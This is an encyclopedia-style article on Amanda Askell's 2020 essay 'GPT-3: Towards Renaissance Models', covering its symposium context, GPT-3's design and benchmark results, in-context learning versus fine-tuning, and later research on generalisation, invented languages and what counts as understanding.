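# Amanda Askell's "GPT-3: Towards Renaissance Models" (2020)

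## The essay, its occasion and the model it describes

"GPT-3: Towards Renaissance Models" is a short essay by the philosopher Amanda Askell about GPT-3, a language model that the company OpenAI presented in 2020. A language model is trained to predict the next word in a text and can then generate text of its own. Askell's main claim is that GPT-3 deserved attention for its range. OpenAI had not trained it for any particular task, yet it did many different tasks fairly well when given an instruction and perhaps a few examples. She wrote that it was still far from doing most tasks as well as people do. The essay runs to about a thousand words, and its only experiments are a handful of prompts that she tried herself.

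### The symposium

Askell wrote the essay for *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a collection of nine short contributions published on 30 July 2020 by Daily Nous, a news blog for professional philosophers. Annette Zimmermann, a political philosopher then at the University of York, guest-edited the collection and contributed to it. The series explicitly asks for brief thoughts that might start a discussion rather than worked-out positions, and Zimmermann thanked her contributors for writing at very short notice, so readers shouldn't expect a theory of machine generality from Askell's essay. The editor of Daily Nous later recalled that most readers at the time had never heard of GPT-3 and had no idea what a large language model was, which helps explain why Askell spends so much of the essay on basic explanation.

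GPT-3 was already attracting attention outside philosophy. Zimmermann's introduction describes technologists who hoped, or feared, that it brought artificial general intelligence (AGI) a step closer. AGI is a disputed term, often used for a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Others, including OpenAI's own chief executive, thought such talk was badly overstated.

Zimmermann placed Askell's essay in a group on consciousness and intelligence. In the same group, David Chalmers (New York University) saw hints of general intelligence in the model, and Carlos Montemayor (San Francisco State) argued that genuine communication needs forms of attention that GPT-3 lacked. In a second group, on power and justice, Zimmermann wrote about the social biases that the model reproduces from its training text. Also in that group, Justin Khoo (MIT) argued for regulating bots in the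 name of free speech, and Regina Rini (York University, Canada) described GPT-3 as a statistical abstraction of what millions of people had written. The remaining contributors wrote about creativity and understanding. C. Thi Nguyen (Utah) worried that companies would train art-making systems on crude measures such as clicks. Henry Shevlin (Cambridge) reported how easily he had slipped into treating the program as a person. Shannon Vallor (Edinburgh) denied that it understood anything, because she takes understanding to be a lifelong social labour that no single performance can amount to.

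Askell's topic, the range of tasks GPT-3 can perform, was perhaps the least dramatic of the nine in the symposium. Zimmermann presented the symposium to a policy audience in Princeton CITP's *GPT-3 Raises Complex Questions for Philosophy and Policy*. She quoted Khoo, Rini, Chalmers and Vallor, and listed Askell without discussing her argument.

Askell was also the only contributor who worked for an AI company, and the company was the one that had made the model. She is one of the 31 authors of the technical paper on GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Its list of contributions credits her and Girish Sastry with the human evaluations, in which people tried to tell news articles generated by GPT-3 from articles by human writers, and found it difficult. She was also among the ten who wrote the text. Other members of the team trained the model and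 ran it on the benchmarks (fixed sets of questions for comparing systems) from which her essay takes its firmest evidence. So she knew the system at first hand, and she had some stake in its reputation. She had come to this work from philosophy, with degrees from Oxford and New York University. In 2021 she left to join the group that founded Anthropic, another AI company, where she now leads the team that shapes the character of its chatbot Claude, according to Valentine (2026), in *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*

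### What GPT-3 was

GPT-3 works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in the training text. Training thus lowers the average of −log *p*(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole body of text. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

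This approach was not new in 2020. GPT-3 has the same design as GPT-2, OpenAI's model from the year before, except that some of its layers restrict which earlier tokens the network draws on. Both are transformers, a type of neural network that weighs the earlier tokens in a text by their relevance to the current one. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2 and 17 billion for the next largest transformer language model at the time. Brown and colleagues note that researchers had already built networks with up to 100 billion parameters, but those used only a small fraction of their parameters on each pass, whereas GPT-3 used all of them.

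Askell tells her readers to think of GPT-3 as an experiment in scaling up the algorithms of the previous few years, which is a fair description. The team trained eight models of the same general design, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens, and compared them. Prediction error fell smoothly as the computing power used in training rose, close to a power law that earlier work had found. Training the largest model took several thousand petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with tens for GPT-2. One petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second.

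The 300 billion tokens came from five collections:

| Collection | Share of training | Passes through it | Size in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common Crawl (web pages, filtered) | 60% | 0.44 | 410 billion |
| WebText2 (web pages gathered from links) | 22% | 2.9 | 19 billion |
| Books1 (books from the internet) | 8% | 1.9 | 12 billion |
| Books2 (books from the internet) | 8% | 0.43 | 55 billion |
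| English Wikipedia | 3% | 3.4 | 3 billion |

The collections' shares of the training data were not proportional to their sizes, because the team drew more often on those it thought better written. The model was trained on all of Wikipedia more than three times, but on less than half of the filtered web pages. Filtering had already cut 45 terabytes of compressed web text to 570 gigabytes, with the help of a program trained to tell ordinary pages from text of higher quality.

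Askell credits the diversity of this material for the model's ability to adapt to new tasks. The same material makes that ability harder to measure, since a web crawl may contain questions that researchers later use to test the model. Brown and colleagues tried to find and delete such overlaps, but a bug left some in place, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They later estimated the effect of the remaining overlaps and judged it minimal for most of their tests, though they marked or withheld a few results.

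### Prompts in place of training

Until then, the standard way to get good results from a language model was fine-tuning: further training on examples of one task, which changes the parameters. It typically takes thousands of labelled examples, sometimes hundreds of thousands, and a fresh set for each task. Brown and colleagues left GPT-3's parameters alone and put the task into the prompt, the text that the model has to continue. They call this in-context learning. A prompt for translation might look like this:

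```
Translate English to French.
dog → chien
bread → pain
cheese →
```

The model answers correctly if it continues with "fromage". This prompt is a small few-shot test because it contains more than one worked example. It would be a one-shot test with only the dog example, and a zero-shot test with no examples, only the instruction. Few-shot prompts for GPT-3 usually contained between 10 and 100 examples, because the model could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. For multiple-choice questions, the testers mostly compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, adjusted for length, and counted the most likely answer as its choice.

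One-shot testing is closest to how people often receive a task, with an instruction and one demonstration. Zero-shot testing can be unfair even to a human. In the paper's example, someone told to make a table of world records for the 200 metres may reasonably wonder what the columns should be.

"Learning" here does not change the model's parameters, so whatever the model picks up from the examples in a prompt is lost once the prompt is gone. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model works out a new task on the spot or recognises one it met in training, and they chose a term that covers both.

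### The argument in outline

Askell begins by asking what the limits of this approach are, what it means to say that such a model generalises or understands, and how to evaluate its abilities. She then describes the model and shows its adaptability with a comic story she had it write, in which Georg Cantor, the founder of set theory, visits Hilbert's hotel. This imaginary hotel has infinitely many rooms and can take new guests even when it is full.

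Askell then explains that GPT-3 is interesting because of in-context learning. She argues that larger models capture more of the complexity in their training data and can apply it to tasks they weren't trained to do. GPT-3 matched the best fine-tuned models on some tasks, such as TriviaQA, a benchmark of general-knowledge questions. She compares the models to students sitting exams to explain that GPT-3 does many things pretty well, while a fine-tuned model does one thing very well. In one demonstration, GPT-3 completes a sentence about the hard problem of consciousness (why there is any experience at all) and includes a made-up quotation attributed to the philosopher Thomas Nagel. In another, it finds the rule behind a language she invented. These examples lead her to ask whether the model is generalising or only combining things it has already seen, and she doubts that the two are easy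 to tell apart.

She calls the Cantor story "cherry-picked" and says the other two samples are the first outputs she got. The samples show what the model could do on a given occasion. The benchmarks are a better measure of how reliably it could do so, and their results were more mixed.

The section on philosophy opens with GPT-3's weaknesses. On many tasks it did not outperform the best fine-tuned models, and some abilities improved less with size than others. For instance, it struggled to judge whether a statement follows from a text or contradicts it. Askell suggests this may be because a short prompt fails to convey the task, in which case a bad score would partly reflect the prompt. The model also had no stable identity, since it took on whatever name and opinions a prompt supplied.

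She then turns to what philosophers could contribute. She would like them to predict what models of this kind can and cannot do, and above all to find tasks, such as simple reasoning, that are easy for people and hard for the models. She also wants help with concepts. She thinks it is difficult to say whether GPT-3 understands language until we have a more precise account of understanding and a way to tell which models have it. She asks, but does not answer, whether understanding requires a model to be able to refer to the world or to have data other than text.

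Askell concludes that GPT-3 is "not some kind of human-level AI", but that it does show that interesting things happen when language models get bigger. She also invites readers to work on the overlap between machine learning and philosophy, where she says there is easy and worthwhile work to do. She asked GPT-3 how to end the essay and used its second attempt as the closing words.

Askell uses the word "renaissance" in her title but never defines it. The obvious guess is that she had in mind the "Renaissance man", a person accomplished in many fields, which would suit her emphasis on breadth. "Towards" would then mean that GPT-3 is a step towards such a model but not yet one itself. The text neither confirms nor rules out either reading.

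### The remark on moral status

Near the end of the section on philosophy, Askell asks whether a machine learning model could matter morally for its own sake, a question she has returned to in her later career. She notes that people look for signs of sentience, the capacity to feel, in animals' behaviour and in the structure and evolution of their nervous systems, and asks what, if anything, would count as such a sign in a model. She concedes that the question may be premature, but thinks that asking it too early probably does little harm, whereas "there could be a lot of harm in contemplating it too late".

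The argument weighs two possible mistakes against each other and does not depend on the claim that GPT-3 felt anything. It supports only inquiry, not any particular treatment of models in the meantime. Its weaker part is the assumption that early attention to the question has few downsides. Shevlin, in the same symposium, expected people to grow attached to such systems and perhaps to demand rights for them, however misplaced the feeling. Serious talk of machine sentience could plausibly encourage that.

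Anthropic, where Askell now works, has since taken a similar position. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), of which she is the primary author, describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain, but the issue as "live enough to warrant caution". A rule against cruelty to the company's models took effect on 12 November 2026 with its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). Shanklin (2026) reported the rule in *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*.

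## Doing many tasks without special training

Askell doesn't set out her argument as premises and a conclusion, but the essay contains most of one. In order, it runs:

1. Larger language models capture more of the structure in their training data.
2. They can apply what they have captured to tasks nobody trained them to do.
3. GPT-3 does this across many tasks, and on some it matches the best fine-tuned models.
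4. GPT-3 differs from earlier language models mainly in scale.
5. So scaling moves language models towards broad competence.

Askell states the first four steps in nearly these words. The last step is an interpretation of her title, and she doesn't predict how far the trend will go. Brown and colleagues, including Askell, expected that scaling pure next-word prediction would eventually hit limits. They thought researchers would probably have to add something else, such as learning goals from people, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or images.

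A comparison of eight models of different sizes in the same paper gives good evidence that size matters. Given examples in the prompt, the largest model got every two-digit addition right, while the next largest, with 13 billion parameters, got only about half right. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, few-shot scores also rose faster with size than zero-shot scores, so the larger models seem to have benefited more from the examples. But all eight models trained on the same mixture of text, so the comparison doesn't show how much the diversity of the text, which Askell also credits, contributed. GPT-2 had learned from a far smaller collection, filtered to keep only English, so "scale" in the fourth step has to cover the data as well as the parameters.

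### The exam comparison

Askell explains the difference between fine-tuning and in-context learning by comparing models to students. Fine-tuning is like cramming for one exam, which makes the student do much better on that exam and possibly worse on others. In-context learning is like taking an exam after reading the instructions and some sample questions. GPT-3 may do worse than a fine-tuned model on the task that model was trained for, but it can do pretty well on many different tasks.

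The comparison to a student works well for readers new to the subject, but it understates how prepared GPT-3 was, since the model had been trained on hundreds of billions of words.

The comparison also combines three things that a system can have separately: a wide range of tasks it can do, a high level of skill at each, and the ability to adapt on the spot to the task in the prompt. In the same symposium, Chalmers gives an example of a program with skill but not range. Melanie Mitchell spent years writing Copycat, which solves letter puzzles (if abc goes to abd, what does iijjkk go to?) and does nothing else. When she tried GPT-3 on these puzzles, it did reasonably well, but not as well as Copycat.

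GPT-3's results show that how well it performs a task is different from how much it improves when given examples. On the Winograd schemas, which ask what a pronoun refers to, it scored a high 88.3% with no examples and barely improved with several, to 88.6%. In another test, it had to unscramble words whose letters had been cycled round, such as "lyinevitab" for "inevitably". It solved 4% of these with no examples and 38% with a hundred, a large gain that still left most of them unsolved.

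Askell says GPT-3 does "pretty well" at many tasks, whereas a Renaissance polymath is supposed to excel at many. If the title alludes to such people, GPT-3 is still far from matching them. Askell must also be judging "pretty well" against other models rather than people, since she puts GPT-3 far below human level on most tasks. One exception was analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, on which GPT-3 scored 65% with examples in the prompt, while the average applicant had scored 57%.

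### GPT-3 against the best earlier systems

The table shows GPT-3's few-shot scores beside the best earlier results that Brown and colleagues list, in per cent correct.

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-3, few-shot | Best earlier result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | General-knowledge questions | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| LAMBADA | Give the last word of a passage | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| WebQuestions | Factual questions | 41.5 | 45.5 |
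| Natural Questions | Factual questions, often on fine detail | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| HellaSwag | Pick the best ending to a story or instructions | 79.3 | 85.6 |
| StoryCloze | Pick the right last sentence of a story | 87.7 | 91.8 |

Askell writes that GPT-3 reached the state of the art on TriviaQA with a single example. It scored 68.0%, the same as RAG, a fine-tuned system that looks up passages in an index of 21 million documents before it answers. Her claim is right if a tie counts, but GPT-3 needed more examples to beat RAG. The tie is still impressive because GPT-3 couldn't look anything up. The best fine-tuned system with the same restriction had scored 60.5%, and GPT-3 beat that with no examples.

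GPT-3's apparently bigger win, on LAMBADA, is little evidence of how it compares with specialist models. The benchmark has no training set for fine-tuning, and the earlier record belonged to Turing-NLG, the largest model of this kind before GPT-3, so a larger language model beat a smaller one. Part of the gain came from the prompt, whose fill-in-the-blank examples made it clear that the answer was exactly one word. With that format, even the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 beat Turing-NLG. Brown and colleagues also found a substantial amount of LAMBADA's text in the training data, but the score on the part they judged clean was within 0.5% of the score on the whole benchmark.

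TriviaQA is therefore the only task in the table where GPT-3 clearly beat a fine-tuned system. GPT-3 did much worse on some benchmarks outside the table. On the high-school part of RACE, a set of English exams, it scored 46.8%, compared with a previous best of 90.0%. On WiC, a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, which is no better than random guessing.

SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, probably best shows what "pretty well" meant. GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task, slightly above the 69.0 that BERT-Large, a widely used model from 2018, scored after fine-tuning on 125,000 examples. The best fine-tuned system scored 89.0.

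### Whether generalists overtook specialists

By 2023, general models had largely overtaken specially trained ones on standard language benchmarks. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 beat the best systems with benchmark-specific training on every dataset in OpenAI's comparison except DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic. However, OpenAI had included part of the training set for one of the benchmarks, the maths test GSM-8K, in GPT-4's own training data, so GPT-4 also had some specific training for that test.

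Competitive programming allows a closer comparison, because OpenAI built both the general and the specialised systems, which it describes in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). To make the specialised system, o1-ioi, the company took o1, a general model that works through a problem at length before answering, and trained it further on programming problems. It then added a hand-built procedure that generated thousands of candidate programs, grouped those that behaved alike and chose up to 50 to submit. On the contest site Codeforces, o1 had a rating of 1673 and o1-ioi reached 2214. OpenAI's next general model, o3, reached 2724 without any such procedure. On the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, o3 scored 396 out of 600, above the gold-medal mark of about 360, while o1-ioi scored 213.

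I read the comparison between o3 and the specialised o1 as evidence that a specialist's lead can be short-lived, but not that generality beats specialisation. Specialising o1 raised its rating by more than 500 points, and OpenAI gave o3, a newer generalist model, much more reinforcement learning.

A specialised system has since set the record. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the chip company NVIDIA fine-tuned a large open model on contest problems. The team then ran it in a loop that submitted programs, collected the scores and generated improved versions. During IOI 2026, under the contestants' time and submission limits, the system scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27. It was the first AI system to outscore the top contestant on an IOI problem set.

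However, the specialist had been trained on worked solutions generated by a general model, GLM-5.2. When each model got one attempt at the IOI 2025 problems, GLM-5.2 earned 66.0% of the points and the specialist earned 59.4%. Much of the winning margin therefore probably came from the loop of repeated attempts, which used up to 760 processors at once. Ficek and colleagues don't report running a general model through the same loop at IOI 2026, so the contest results don't show which kind of model would have done better with it.

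In medicine the evidence is mixed. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), medical specialists graded answers to real clinical questions and rated a specialised clinical tool as more accurate and more useful than GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. But the paper also cites a recent study with the opposite result. For models that interpret medical images, *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) reports that specialist models had inconsistent advantages over generalist models, which often matched or beat them after a little fine-tuning (cramming, in Askell's terms).

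### Cramming under controlled conditions

These systems differ in size, age and training, so testing the exam comparison itself requires teaching one model the same material in both ways. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues noted in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023) that earlier comparisons had used models of different sizes. When they matched the models and the number of examples, they found that fine-tuned models could generalise well beyond the kind of data they were trained on.

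Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught 18 open models artificial languages that could not have been in the models' training data. They either fine-tuned the models on strings from a language or put the same strings in the prompt. They scored each model on whether it gave grammatical strings a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. Fine-tuning generally worked better on the language taught. On other languages the two methods did equally well, and both worked only when the new language was similar to the one taught. Larger models were better at in-context learning but not at fine-tuning, which fits Askell's premise about size. Ghosh and colleagues also compare the methods to exams, with fine-tuning as a closed-book exam and in-context learning as an open-book one.

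In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues found that in-context learning did better than fine-tuning. They gave a Google model invented facts, such as that femp are more dangerous than glon, and asked whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. On one set of reversed questions, about fictional celebrities, the model answered nearly all correctly with the facts in its prompt and almost none after fine-tuning on them. But fine-tuning improved greatly, and in many cases beat in-context learning, when the researchers had a model spell out what followed from the facts and added those inferences to the training data.

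The evidence supports Askell's claim that cramming for an exam helps on that exam. Support is weaker for her suggestion that crammers may do worse on other exams, which seems to depend on what they crammed. The experiments also tested closely related material, whereas the exams in her comparison are in different subjects.

### Whether abilities rise together

A model might do many tasks because one ability underlies them all, or because its developers worked on each task separately. Askell doesn't choose between these explanations, but inferring a general trend from GPT-3 is much safer if the first is true.

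Models' scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how the same models ranked on 17 benchmarks. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was nearly as high for benchmarks of different kinds, such as maths and coding (0.68), as for benchmarks of the same kind (0.79). Some of this agreement is trivial, because a model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any test.

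Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for a common factor using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. One such sum accounts for about half of the variation, and every benchmark has a positive weight in that sum. The scores come from Epoch AI's index of general capability and are somewhat uneven. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, some come from the group's own consistent tests and others from outside tests with varying set-ups.

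A common factor of this size fits either explanation. Epoch AI calls them the "deep" world, in which one ability drives everything, and the "contingent" world, in which developers pay for each improvement separately and happen to pay for many at once. It finds a little evidence for the contingent world in a weaker second factor, which it names "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models score highest on it. These models were good at long tasks on a computer and less good at vision and advanced maths, which matches what Anthropic was thought to be working on. Epoch AI gives more weight to the large sums developers spend on specialised training data as evidence for the contingent world.

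GPT-3 is an unusually clean test case, and it supports Askell's view. OpenAI hadn't trained it specifically for any of the benchmarks, so task-specific training can't explain the range of tasks it can do. But if a single ability produces both 71% on trivia and chance-level results on word senses, that ability must be rather uneven.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, asks whether the common factor in models' benchmark scores has changed over time. He points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" for the correlation between abilities, not their number, so doing a wide range of tasks isn't enough to show it. On four benchmarks, the common factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when models trained for long reasoning arrived. This would fit the idea that scale improved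 all abilities together and later training weakened the correlation between them. The evidence is weak, though, because the earlier figure rests on eight models and the later one on four, and Krakauer calls such results provisional.

### Training after pre-training

The success of later general models supports Askell's argument less than it first appears to, because scale is no longer their main difference from GPT-3. In *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026) argue that OpenAI's later models differ from GPT-3 in more than size and accuracy. OpenAI trained them on human feedback, gave them tools and, in GPT-5, used a router to choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model.

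Such later training can have a large effect. *The LALA Benchmark*, a 2026 test of literary and linguistic analysis, evaluated two base models, which have had only the initial training on text. Human graders gave one of them, DeepSeek V3 Base, 2.7% of the available marks, far less than later-trained versions of the same model received. The testers used different prompts and length limits for the two kinds of model, which probably accounts for some of the gap. The prompts may also have failed to convey the task, as Askell suspected with GPT-3, so later training may partly bring out abilities that scale had already produced.

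Model size also still helps. Ficek and colleagues gave a small model three rounds of fine-tuning on 1.2 million worked solutions, then trained it with reinforcement learning. A much larger model did better after one round of fine-tuning on fewer than half as many solutions, although it had also already been through reinforcement learning.

In the exam comparison, a current general model is like a student who has crammed for a very large number of exams. Cramming on that scale could produce the breadth Askell described without the mechanism she had in mind. Epoch AI suggests testing this with a benchmark that measures something unusual, to see whether scores on it follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what the models trained on, so they can't tell which tasks would be unusual for the models.

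## Generalisation, understanding and identity

In one sample, Askell gave GPT-3 a task in Roish, a language she made up, and the model's first output followed the rule. Roish was very unlikely to be in the training data, but Askell thought the model had seen enough similar patterns to identify the rule. She asked whether it was generalising to a new task or merely combining things it had already seen, and whether there is a meaningful difference. She left both questions open, saying only that she had begun to doubt that the two are easy to tell apart.

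One example can't settle this, because an invented language rules out a memorised answer but not a familiar kind of answer. If the language formed its plurals by adding a syllable, for instance, the words would be new, but many real languages form plurals in much the same way.

### From recognising a task to learning one

Brown and colleagues describe the same uncertainty as a spectrum. At one end, the examples in the prompt are just like examples in the training data. Further along, the task is familiar but the format is new, and beyond that the model adapts to a particular style of a general task such as answering questions. At the far end, it learns a skill from scratch. Translation has to be near the familiar end, since a prompt can't hold enough French to learn the language from. They think unscrambling words and using invented words are probably near the other end. They add that it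 isn't clear what people learn from scratch either.

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 by giving it the definition of an invented word and asking for a sentence that used it. A person wrote the first sentence as an example, and GPT-3 then wrote sentences for five more words in a row, with no retries. Given that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, GPT-3 wrote "We screeghed at each other for several minutes", after which the fighters went outside and ate ice cream. The past tense is plausible, and the scene makes sense if the swords are toys. However, only the word was new, and GPT-3 could take the grammar, the verb ending and the idea of a sword fight from ordinary English. The test therefore seems further from learning a skill from nothing than Brown and colleagues suggest.

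Arithmetic allows a better check for memorisation. The team searched the training data for the 2,000 three-digit additions in its test and found only 17. GPT-3 got 80% of the additions right, so it can't have memorised most of the answers, and its mistakes often included failing to carry a 1. But it got only about a quarter of four-digit sums and a tenth of five-digit sums right, whereas a person who has learned to add can usually manage longer numbers with some care. GPT-3 had apparently learned something that worked on sums it hadn't seen but didn't extend reliably to longer numbers.

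In the comments below the symposium, one reader used the Roish example to argue against Vallor's description of GPT-3 as a triumph of brute force. The commenter is evidently the philosopher Cameron Buckner, since he cites a 2018 paper by Buckner as his own. He points out that predicting the next word is only the model's final step. Before that, the network builds many internal representations of each word in the prompt and of its relations to the other words. The weight it gives each word can also change as the text goes on. Suppose a user writes that she misses Bob, whom she talked to every day and played Frisbee with in the park. The model might continue as if Bob were a man. If she then explains that Bob was her dog, the model should give more weight to the Frisbee and less to the talking.

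Buckner's comment is a good answer to anyone who thinks "it only predicts the next word" explains how the model works. It is weaker evidence that GPT-3 generalises, because he inferred the rich internal structure from the model's design and outputs, and he concedes that nobody yet knew how to interpret what such networks learn. He largely agrees with Askell on her question. He suspects that the distinction between an elaborate memory trick and general learning becomes less clear at this scale, and thinks the answer depends on whether people learn by similar mechanisms.

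### Later tests with unfamiliar languages

Researchers have since run much larger versions of the Roish test. In *Machine Translation from One Book*, Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a grammar book for Kalamang, a newly documented language absent from the models' training data, and asked them to translate between Kalamang and English. The models translated well enough to suggest that they had learned the language from the book.

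In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) asked which part of the book had helped. They separated the translated sentences and word pairs, which make up less than a fifth of the text, from the grammar explanations, and gave each part to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how much a translation's characters and words overlap with those of a reference translation.

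| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples alone did as well as the whole book in one direction of translation and nearly as well in the other. The explanations also seem to help on their own, but they contain Kalamang words too. Aycock and colleagues found that the scores depended closely on how many of the test's words appeared in the prompt, and that this accounted for the whole book's small advantage. They found no evidence that the model used the explanations effectively for translation. It could use grammar for some other purposes, though. When they replaced the explanations with a linguistic database's standardised descriptions of features such as word order, the model got slightly better at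 telling real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones.

Familiar vocabulary also matters for invented languages. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 21 of them, including Esperanto and Klingon. Some borrow their words from natural languages. The Interlingua for "all human beings are born free" begins "Tote le esseres human", which an English speaker can half read. Others, such as Kotava, use made-up words. When translating into English, the models with publicly available parameters averaged 35.2 on the borrowed vocabularies and 14.5 on the made-up ones, on the same scale as above. Adding dictionary entries to the prompt helped more with the made-up vocabularies, as expected if the models had been relying on words learned in training. Human learners also find Interlingua easier than Kotava, so this reliance doesn't set models apart from people.

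Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-5 directly with people in *The Gold Medals in an Empty Room*. They invented a language, Camlang, with a combination of features that no known language has, and wrote a grammar book and a dictionary for it. They then translated a test of common-sense questions into Camlang. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 98% in English but only 47% in Camlang. People working from the same two books scored 87% in Camlang, only a few points below their score in English. Liu and colleagues found some signs of reasoning about the grammar in GPT-5's correct answers, but most of those answers came from matching individual words.

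Models can get better at using such material. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained small models to translate with dictionary entries, sample sentences and grammar passages in the prompt. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on correct translations and trained another by reinforcement learning, with a reward for translations close to the reference. They tested both copies on five languages not used in this training. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original model averaged 0.18, the copy trained by reinforcement learning 0.27 and the fine-tuned copy 0.09. On the varieties of Romansh, a Swiss language, that both copies had trained on, the fine-tuned copy scored 0.60 and the reinforcement learning copy 0.52.

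The fine-tuned copy clearly fits what Askell's exam comparison predicts, since cramming for some languages made the model worse at others. The other copy's improvement suggests that using unfamiliar material is a skill a model can learn and apply to new languages, although 0.27 is still a poor translation score.

These experiments suggest that Askell was right about single examples but perhaps too pessimistic about telling the two behaviours apart. Researchers can vary how much of a task is familiar and measure how far performance falls. It fell a long way in these tests, and the models gained much more from matching words than from rules they had to apply for the first time. The Kalamang and Camlang tests used models that have since been surpassed, so they don't show how well the best current models would do.

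### Mathematics and recombination

The same question has come up again in arguments over AI's results in mathematics. In the 2026 dispute over whether AGI has arrived, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus objected that these results recombine known techniques.

Later proofs weaken this objection. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the company published the proof along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result also implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle, and mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

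In one sense every proof is a recombination, because each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so the objection would also apply to human mathematicians. The objection is stronger as the claim that models never contribute a new technique. Checking a proof by computer can't settle that claim, so someone would have to trace where the proof's main ideas came from. But even if every technique in the local smoothing proof was already known, the result would be no less of an achievement, because specialists had failed to find the right combination for 35 years.

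This is stronger evidence about what language models can become than about GPT-3. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning well because a program can often check the answers, so the success may be due as much to that training as to the scaling that interested Askell.

### Tasks that are easy for people

Askell hoped that philosophers would find tasks that people do easily and language models do badly. Brown and colleagues had already found one such task, which was to restore words spelled backwards, such as "stcejbo" for "objects". GPT-3 succeeded less than 1% of the time, even with a hundred examples in the prompt, probably in part because it works with tokens rather than single letters.

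Askell's own example of a weakness was natural language inference, the task of judging whether a statement follows from a text. Brown and colleagues tested this with ANLI, a three-round benchmark of questions chosen because existing models got them wrong. Random guessing would score about 33%. With 50 examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 36.8%, 34.0% and 40.2% on the three rounds. Only the third score is clearly better than guessing, and the best fine-tuned system scored 48.3% on that round.

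The third round gives some support to Askell's suggestion that a short prompt hadn't conveyed the task, since the score was only 34.5% with no examples. But fifty examples is a lot of explanation, and they made almost no difference in the first two rounds. On WiC, a test of word senses, the team tried several ways of phrasing the question and none worked well.

Brown and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-3 may be at a disadvantage when it has to look back and compare two passages, because it processes text in one direction only. They didn't test this, and both explanations could be partly true.

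The best-known current test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. Its small game-like environments come without instructions, so players have to work out the goal and how to reach it by trial and error. People could solve all of them, while the leading models scored under 1%. According to ARC Prize, by November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test set-up and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

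Here the designers deliberately withhold the information that Askell thought GPT-3 might be missing, so working out what to do is part of the test. The difference of almost 30 points between the two set-ups also supports her broader point that a score partly reflects how the testers present the task. Philosophers who take up her request will probably find tasks that separate people from the best models, but this one did so for only about eight months.

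### What would count as understanding

Askell asks for a more precise account of understanding, and there is good reason to want one, because test results can't show whether a model understands anything unless people agree on what understanding is. She uses the word rather freely herself when she suggests that GPT-3 may "not understand what's being asked", where it seems to mean only identifying the task.

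In her contribution to the symposium, Vallor argues that understanding can't occur in an isolated piece of behaviour, however clever, because it is the continuing work of building and repairing the connections that hold a shared world together. GPT-3 has no history of such work and produces each text with no tie to its earlier ones. Her example is an essay on whether AI can be conscious, which the philosopher Raphaël Millière had GPT-3 write. The model changed its position every few sentences, whereas a person writing such an essay would be trying to build a view that holds up under questioning. Vallor concludes that no larger version of GPT-3 would understand either, since nothing in its design does this continuing work.

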